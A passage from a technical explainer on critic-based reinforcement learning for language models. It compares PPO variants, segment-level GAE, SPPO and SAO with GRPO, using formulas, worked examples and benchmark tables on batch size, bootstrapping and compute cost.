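Another approach keeps the ordinary critic but uses fewer of its predictions. When lambda is below 1, GAE bootstraps from the critic after every token, even in the middle of a routine phrase. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bootstraps only at boundaries between segments. It places a boundary wherever the policy generated a low-probability token, on the theory that such tokens tend to mark a new step in the reasoning.

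The only change to GAE's backward recursion is that lambda now depends on the next token:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ starts a segment} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take the earlier five-token response, with residuals of 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and suppose that only token 4 had a low probability. With lambda at 0.5, the advantages are:

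| Token | Ordinary GAE | Segment-level GAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The critic's prediction fell to 0.3 before token 3 and then recovered. Both changes happened within one segment, so they cancel in token 2's advantage, which becomes positive. This is an improvement if the drop was the critic's error, but if token 2 was a mistake that token 3 repaired, segment-level GAE has discarded a correct signal.

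Gong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the bias, which tightens as segments get longer. They assume that the largest possible critic error shrinks toward the end of a response, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that errors grew as solutions progressed. The bound also includes the critic's error at the current prefix, although the critic's value there acts as a baseline, so its error doesn't bias the gradient. The practical results therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

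With Qwen3-8B-Base, segment-level GAE averaged 41.0 on four mathematics tests, while PPO averaged 38.9 with a length-dependent lambda and 38.8 with a lambda of 1. The length-dependent version was slightly better on one of the four tests. The segment-level code needs no extra model or completions, so it assigns credit more precisely with much less compute than VinePPO or a generative critic, though it still depends on the critic's estimates being accurate at segment boundaries.

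### Why PPO can learn with a flat critic

With lambda at 1, PPO doesn't need the critic to locate the important steps, so it can work even with critics this poor at locating them. If the critic gives every token in a response the same value, PPO works much like GRPO, which learns from differences between whole responses. A better critic mainly reduces the number of samples PPO needs.

The average squared advantage at a prefix shows the drawback of a flat critic most clearly. When lambda is 1, this average equals the critic's expected squared error at that prefix, which is $V(1-V)$ plus the squared gap between the critic's prediction and the true value $V$.

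| Situation | True value | Exact critic | Critic that always predicts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the prompt | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| After the right equation | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Correct answer almost certain | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| After a fatal mistake | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The flat critic does most of its harm once the outcome is nearly settled. An exact critic would give tokens after that point advantages close to zero, but the flat critic still gives them large ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, so many of these large updates are probably noise. Large batches average out much of this noise.

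The average is guaranteed to be correct only for the first gradient step on a batch. Li and colleagues point out that over several steps, the critic's errors can change which tokens PPO clips, so different critics can lead to different policies even when lambda is 1.

A flat critic does much more damage when lambda is below 1, because lambda then acts as a steep discount, as it did with the critic that predicted 0 everywhere. Yuan and colleagues' good results with actor lambdas below 1 therefore suggest that their pretrained critic was not flat. This need not conflict with the near-chance results above. Sign accuracy weights tiny and decisive changes equally, so a critic could score near chance and still detect some large changes. Critics also differ in their training, and none of the tests above used Yuan and colleagues' critic.

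These results also bear on *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, which argues that a trained system doesn't necessarily seek reward and that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. The Monte Carlo tests suggest that when lambda is 1 and the critic is nearly flat, PPO reinforces all the steps in a correct response about equally, including irrelevant steps and mistakes that the policy later corrected. PPO favors useful steps mainly by comparing many responses, since a habit that is equally common in successes and failures gains little on average. With a lower lambda, the critic's errors also affect what is reinforced. But the tests measure credit for stretches of text, not for the internal computations that produced them, and they don't test whether a trained model has goals or whether reward is one of them.

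## When a critic is worth its cost

A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory and compute used in training, not counting response generation, but it lets PPO learn from one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of responses for each prompt.

Sampling one response per prompt doesn't by itself reduce the amount of text generated. If each update uses 128 responses, GRPO with groups of 16 covers 8 prompts and PPO covers 128, but both generate about the same amount of text. The critic is worth training only if PPO can reach the same performance with fewer responses in total. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, used more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models, to study when this happens.

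### How batch size can reverse the ranking

Their explanation uses two numbers for each method. The alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In a batch of $\nu$ responses, the noise is about as large as the average gradient.

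For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine similarity between the batch gradient $\hat g_B$ and the true gradient $g$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Let $\mu$ be the method's average gradient. The batch gradient's component along the true gradient averages $c\|\mu\|$, while noise increases the batch gradient's total length to about $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. Dividing the component by the total length gives the formula. Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$, but they can't raise the similarity above $c$.

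GRPO has an alignment of exactly 1 if it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Including each response in its own baseline multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, which doesn't change its direction. PPO with lambda at 1 also has an alignment of 1, apart from any effect of advantage normalization, because the critic is then only a baseline. Lowering lambda usually reduces the noise scale, but with an imperfect critic it can also reduce the alignment.

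The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Alignment is 0.8 for PPO with heavy bootstrapping, 0.98 for PPO with light bootstrapping, and 1 for GRPO. Their noise scales are 200, 1,000, and 2,000, respectively.

| Responses per batch | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
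| 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At small batches, heavy bootstrapping works best because noise is the main problem. Because GRPO's alignment is 1 here, the batch size at which it catches up depends only on PPO's alignment $c$ and the two noise scales:

$$B^* = \frac{c^2\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - c^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 2{,}000 - 200}{1 - 0.64} = 3{,}000$$

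With light bootstrapping, the crossover moves to a batch size of about 23,000. Both similarities are about 0.96 at that size, so the two methods would perform about equally well in practice. If a longer task doubled every noise scale, both crossover batch sizes would double.

### The experiments

Wei and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same policy loss and the same total number of responses per batch to make the comparison fair. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled groups of up to 16. They set the critic lambda to 1 and used VAPO's length-dependent rule for the actor lambda, in which a smaller alpha means more bootstrapping.

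| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small neural network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Responses per batch | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a simulated robot run). As in language model training, each episode gave a single reward at the end. The terminal agents ran commands on an isolated computer, and hidden tests scored the result.

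The control tasks give the clearest evidence about the effect of episode length. In Pendulum with an alpha of 0.1, GRPO overtook PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25 and 65,536 when they had 200. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of the 18 control comparisons. PPO kept its lead only in HalfCheetah, with lighter bootstrapping and episodes of at least 25 actions.

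The team also measured gradients directly in these tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate the true gradient at each checkpoint. The formula's typical error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onward. PPO's noise scale there was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic usually reduced noise but sometimes added it. Lengthening the episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032.

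The average test scores for the language models, in percent, were:

| Task | Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, alpha 0.1 | PPO, alpha 0.5 | PPO, alpha 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
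| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

As in the invented example, PPO leads at small batches, GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version, and the lightly bootstrapped versions end in a tie. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it for language models, because the only gradient measurements outside the control tasks came from a small check of group sizes in mathematics.

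GRPO also seems to need larger batches to catch up on agent tasks than in mathematics, but the evidence is weaker than in Pendulum. With an alpha of 0.5, it caught up with batches of between 256 and 1,024 responses in mathematics, and between 512 and 2,048 on agent tasks. These ranges overlap, although the ranges for an alpha of 1.5 do not.

### The cost in GPU-hours

For terminal agents, PPO with an alpha of 0.5 and 128 responses per batch scored 33.8, slightly above GRPO's 32.9 with 512 responses. The PPO run took an estimated 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. These estimates exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Adding all of it to this PPO run would bring the total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

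At 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. The difference isn't larger because generating text accounts for about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in this setting, and the critic adds only to the training part. A critic's added compute is easier to offset when each response takes more resources to produce. The estimates exclude the computers that agents need to run their commands, and this use grows with the number of responses.

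The agent results come from one training run per setting, so the error bars cover only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. Both PPO variants beat GRPO at both smaller batch sizes, so their lead is less likely to be luck, but its size is uncertain. The number of updates was also fixed. With more updates, GRPO with 128 responses per batch might have reached the same score using between 91 and 342 GPU-hours.

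The critics also received privileged information, namely the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state for agents. In mathematics, an ordinary critic did almost as well, with a test average within 0.3 points of the privileged critic's, even though it explained only 53% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, compared with 97% for the privileged one. Wei and colleagues don't report the same check for agents, so the saving there may depend on this information.

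### One value per prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, reduce the cost by giving up token-level credit. Their critic predicts only the chance of solving the prompt, and every token in the response gets the same advantage:

$$A = R - \hat V(\text{prompt})$$

The critic learns this chance with a cross-entropy loss. The result is ordinary PPO with lambda set to 1 and a critic that deliberately gives every token in a response the same value. Like GRPO, the method compares a whole response with a baseline for its prompt, but the baseline comes from a network instead of a group of responses, so it needs only one response per prompt.

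*SPPO* is motivated by experiments in which token-level critics distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones only near the end. The critics therefore gave the policy little information about the earlier steps. This is a stronger objection than the shrinking of advantages toward zero near the end of a correct response, which *SPPO* treats as a flaw, because an exact critic's advantages would also shrink once the answer was almost certain.

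The average scores on five mathematics tests were:

| Policy | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 44.96 | 44.06 | 47.08 | 48.06 |
| 7 billion parameters | 52.49 | 56.44 | 57.44 | 58.11 |

SPPO did about as well as GRPO and, according to the paper, trained 5.9 times faster. Much of this speedup probably comes from batch size. The published run settings show that both methods used the same number of prompts per iteration, but GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt while SPPO sampled one. A GRPO run with an eighth as many prompts would have used about as much compute per iteration as SPPO, but the paper doesn't include one.

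The comparison with PPO has a similar problem. PPO's settings for the larger model assign 50 of the 200 iterations to critic warm-up, when the policy presumably didn't train, while SPPO had no warm-up.

SPPO's critic is also less accurate than a group average on very easy and very hard prompts. Its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the measured success rates but stayed near the middle of the range, at about 0.5 even for prompts the policy almost never solved. A failed response to such a prompt therefore gets an advantage of −0.5, while GRPO would give it zero whenever the whole group failed. The average gradient is still correct, but the extra noise offsets part of the saving from sampling fewer responses.

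### Smaller critics

A small network may be enough to predict a prompt's difficulty. *SPPO* paired a 1.5-billion-parameter critic with the 7-billion-parameter policy. The average score was 58.56, at least as good as with the full-size critic, and peak memory fell by 12.8%. At 16 bytes per parameter, the smaller critic saves 88 GB of the 224 GB that two full-size models need, or 39%. The measured saving is smaller, presumably because activations and text generation also use memory.

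A token-level critic seems to need more capacity. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that a critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion but failed with one of 14 billion. Two such critics together worked once they were made sufficiently different. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and see the same data make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them adds little. The researchers therefore split the responses to each prompt between the two critics and averaged their predictions.

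Compared with PPO with a full-size critic, this design reduced peak memory by about 20% and saved around 20 seconds per training step. With two four-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored about three points higher than with GRPO. The critics alone may not account for this gain, because the method also ignores the advantages of tokens on which the critics' estimates differ least and changes the exploration bonus. The method needs more than one response per prompt, because each critic needs its own share of the responses. In the experiments, 32 responses per prompt worked well.

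*SAPO* (2026) goes further and removes the separate critic by having one model represent both the policy and the values.

### One response per prompt for long agent tasks

Groups have another drawback when responses vary greatly in length. An agent might finish one attempt at a task in a few minutes and another in an hour, and GRPO can't compute any advantages for the group until the slowest attempt ends. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating during that wait, so the finished attempts become outdated.

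*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by sampling one response per prompt and training on it as soon as it is complete. Its method, SAO, keeps a token-level critic. To make the critic more accurate, SAO pretrains it on a large dataset, updates it twice for every policy update, and freezes its attention layers because they had produced very large gradients. The actor lambda follows the length-dependent rule with an alpha of 1.5, and the critic lambda is 1.

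An agent's history also contains text that the policy didn't write, such as the output of a program. SAO's version of GAE skips this text. For the last token of one action, the residual uses the critic's prediction at the start of the next action:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(\text{start of next action}) - \hat V(\text{end of this action})$$

Unlike in ordinary text generation, this residual can be noisy even with an exact critic, because the same command can produce different outputs.

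To cope with outdated responses, SAO also ignores any token whose probability has fallen below 0.7 times or risen above 6 times its value at sampling time (the limits for coding are different). The researchers added the same masking to GRPO for comparison. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python code while solving the mathematics problems.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with masking | SAO |
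|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores are from before the collapse. Masking accounts for most of SAO's lead over GRPO. The remaining three to four points come from replacing the group of responses to each prompt with a single response and a critic. Both methods used 128 responses per batch in the mathematics runs, so each SAO batch covered 128 prompts, compared with 16 for GRPO.

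Training on a single response per prompt works poorly without a good baseline. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the AIME score fell to 79.8. It fell to 90.6 when they trained the critic's attention layers, and to 95.0 when they updated the critic once per step instead of twice. In another comparison, the better of two critics that estimated one value per turn scored 87.3 after 400 steps, compared with 89.8 for the token-level critic. SPPO's coarser values therefore may not suit agents, whose responses contain many separate decisions.

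Some tasks make it impossible to score a group of responses to the same prompt. A real user, for example, typically reacts to only one. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. SAO adapted faster than a version whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference for a while. Hou and colleagues also used SAO to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, which shows that the method is practical at that scale.

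### Why earlier comparisons disagree

These results help explain why some teams have found PPO better and others have found GRPO better. Hou and colleagues used small batches on long tasks, the conditions in which Wei and colleagues found critics most useful. In the experiments with *SPPO*, ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO, but GRPO had eight times as many responses per iteration, so the larger batch may explain part of its lead.

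The choice of lambda can also affect whether PPO trails GRPO. In Wei and colleagues' math runs with 1,024 responses per batch, PPO was 2.0 points behind GRPO with an alpha of 0.1 and practically level with an alpha of 0.5. *DeepSeek-R1* reported a similar difference between lambdas of 0.95 and 1.

How well the critic is trained also matters. Yuan and colleagues pretrained their critic before comparing PPO with GRPO, and PPO scored higher on competition mathematics. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced SAO on a four-billion-parameter model without pretraining the critic, and this version started well behind GRPO. The table shows its average lead over GRPO on three years of AIME problems, in percentage points.

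| Training step | Mathematics, text only | Mathematics with a Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.9 | −6.0 |
| 500 | −1.7 | +1.4 |

At the start of policy training, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without the tool and −5 with it, far worse than always predicting the average return, but it rose above zero within about 40 steps. A poor early critic can explain the slow start with the tool, but without the tool, the policy fell behind GRPO on the training problems only after about step 50, when the explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a group average is a good enough baseline for a single written solution, while a critic helps more when a response contains several tool calls.

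Longer tasks should delay the point at which GRPO catches up. This may partly explain why Qi and colleagues' critic still beat or matched a critic-free baseline in their larger runs, where the length limit was six times that of Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. Their critic also had other improvements, so length can't be the only reason.

A training run can change methods partway through. Bai and colleagues begin with small groups of responses, which give the policy a usable baseline while the critic learns. Once the critic predicts well enough, they switch to single responses and GAE. They report that this version matched or beat GRPO early in training and later reached higher scores than their reproduction of SAO.
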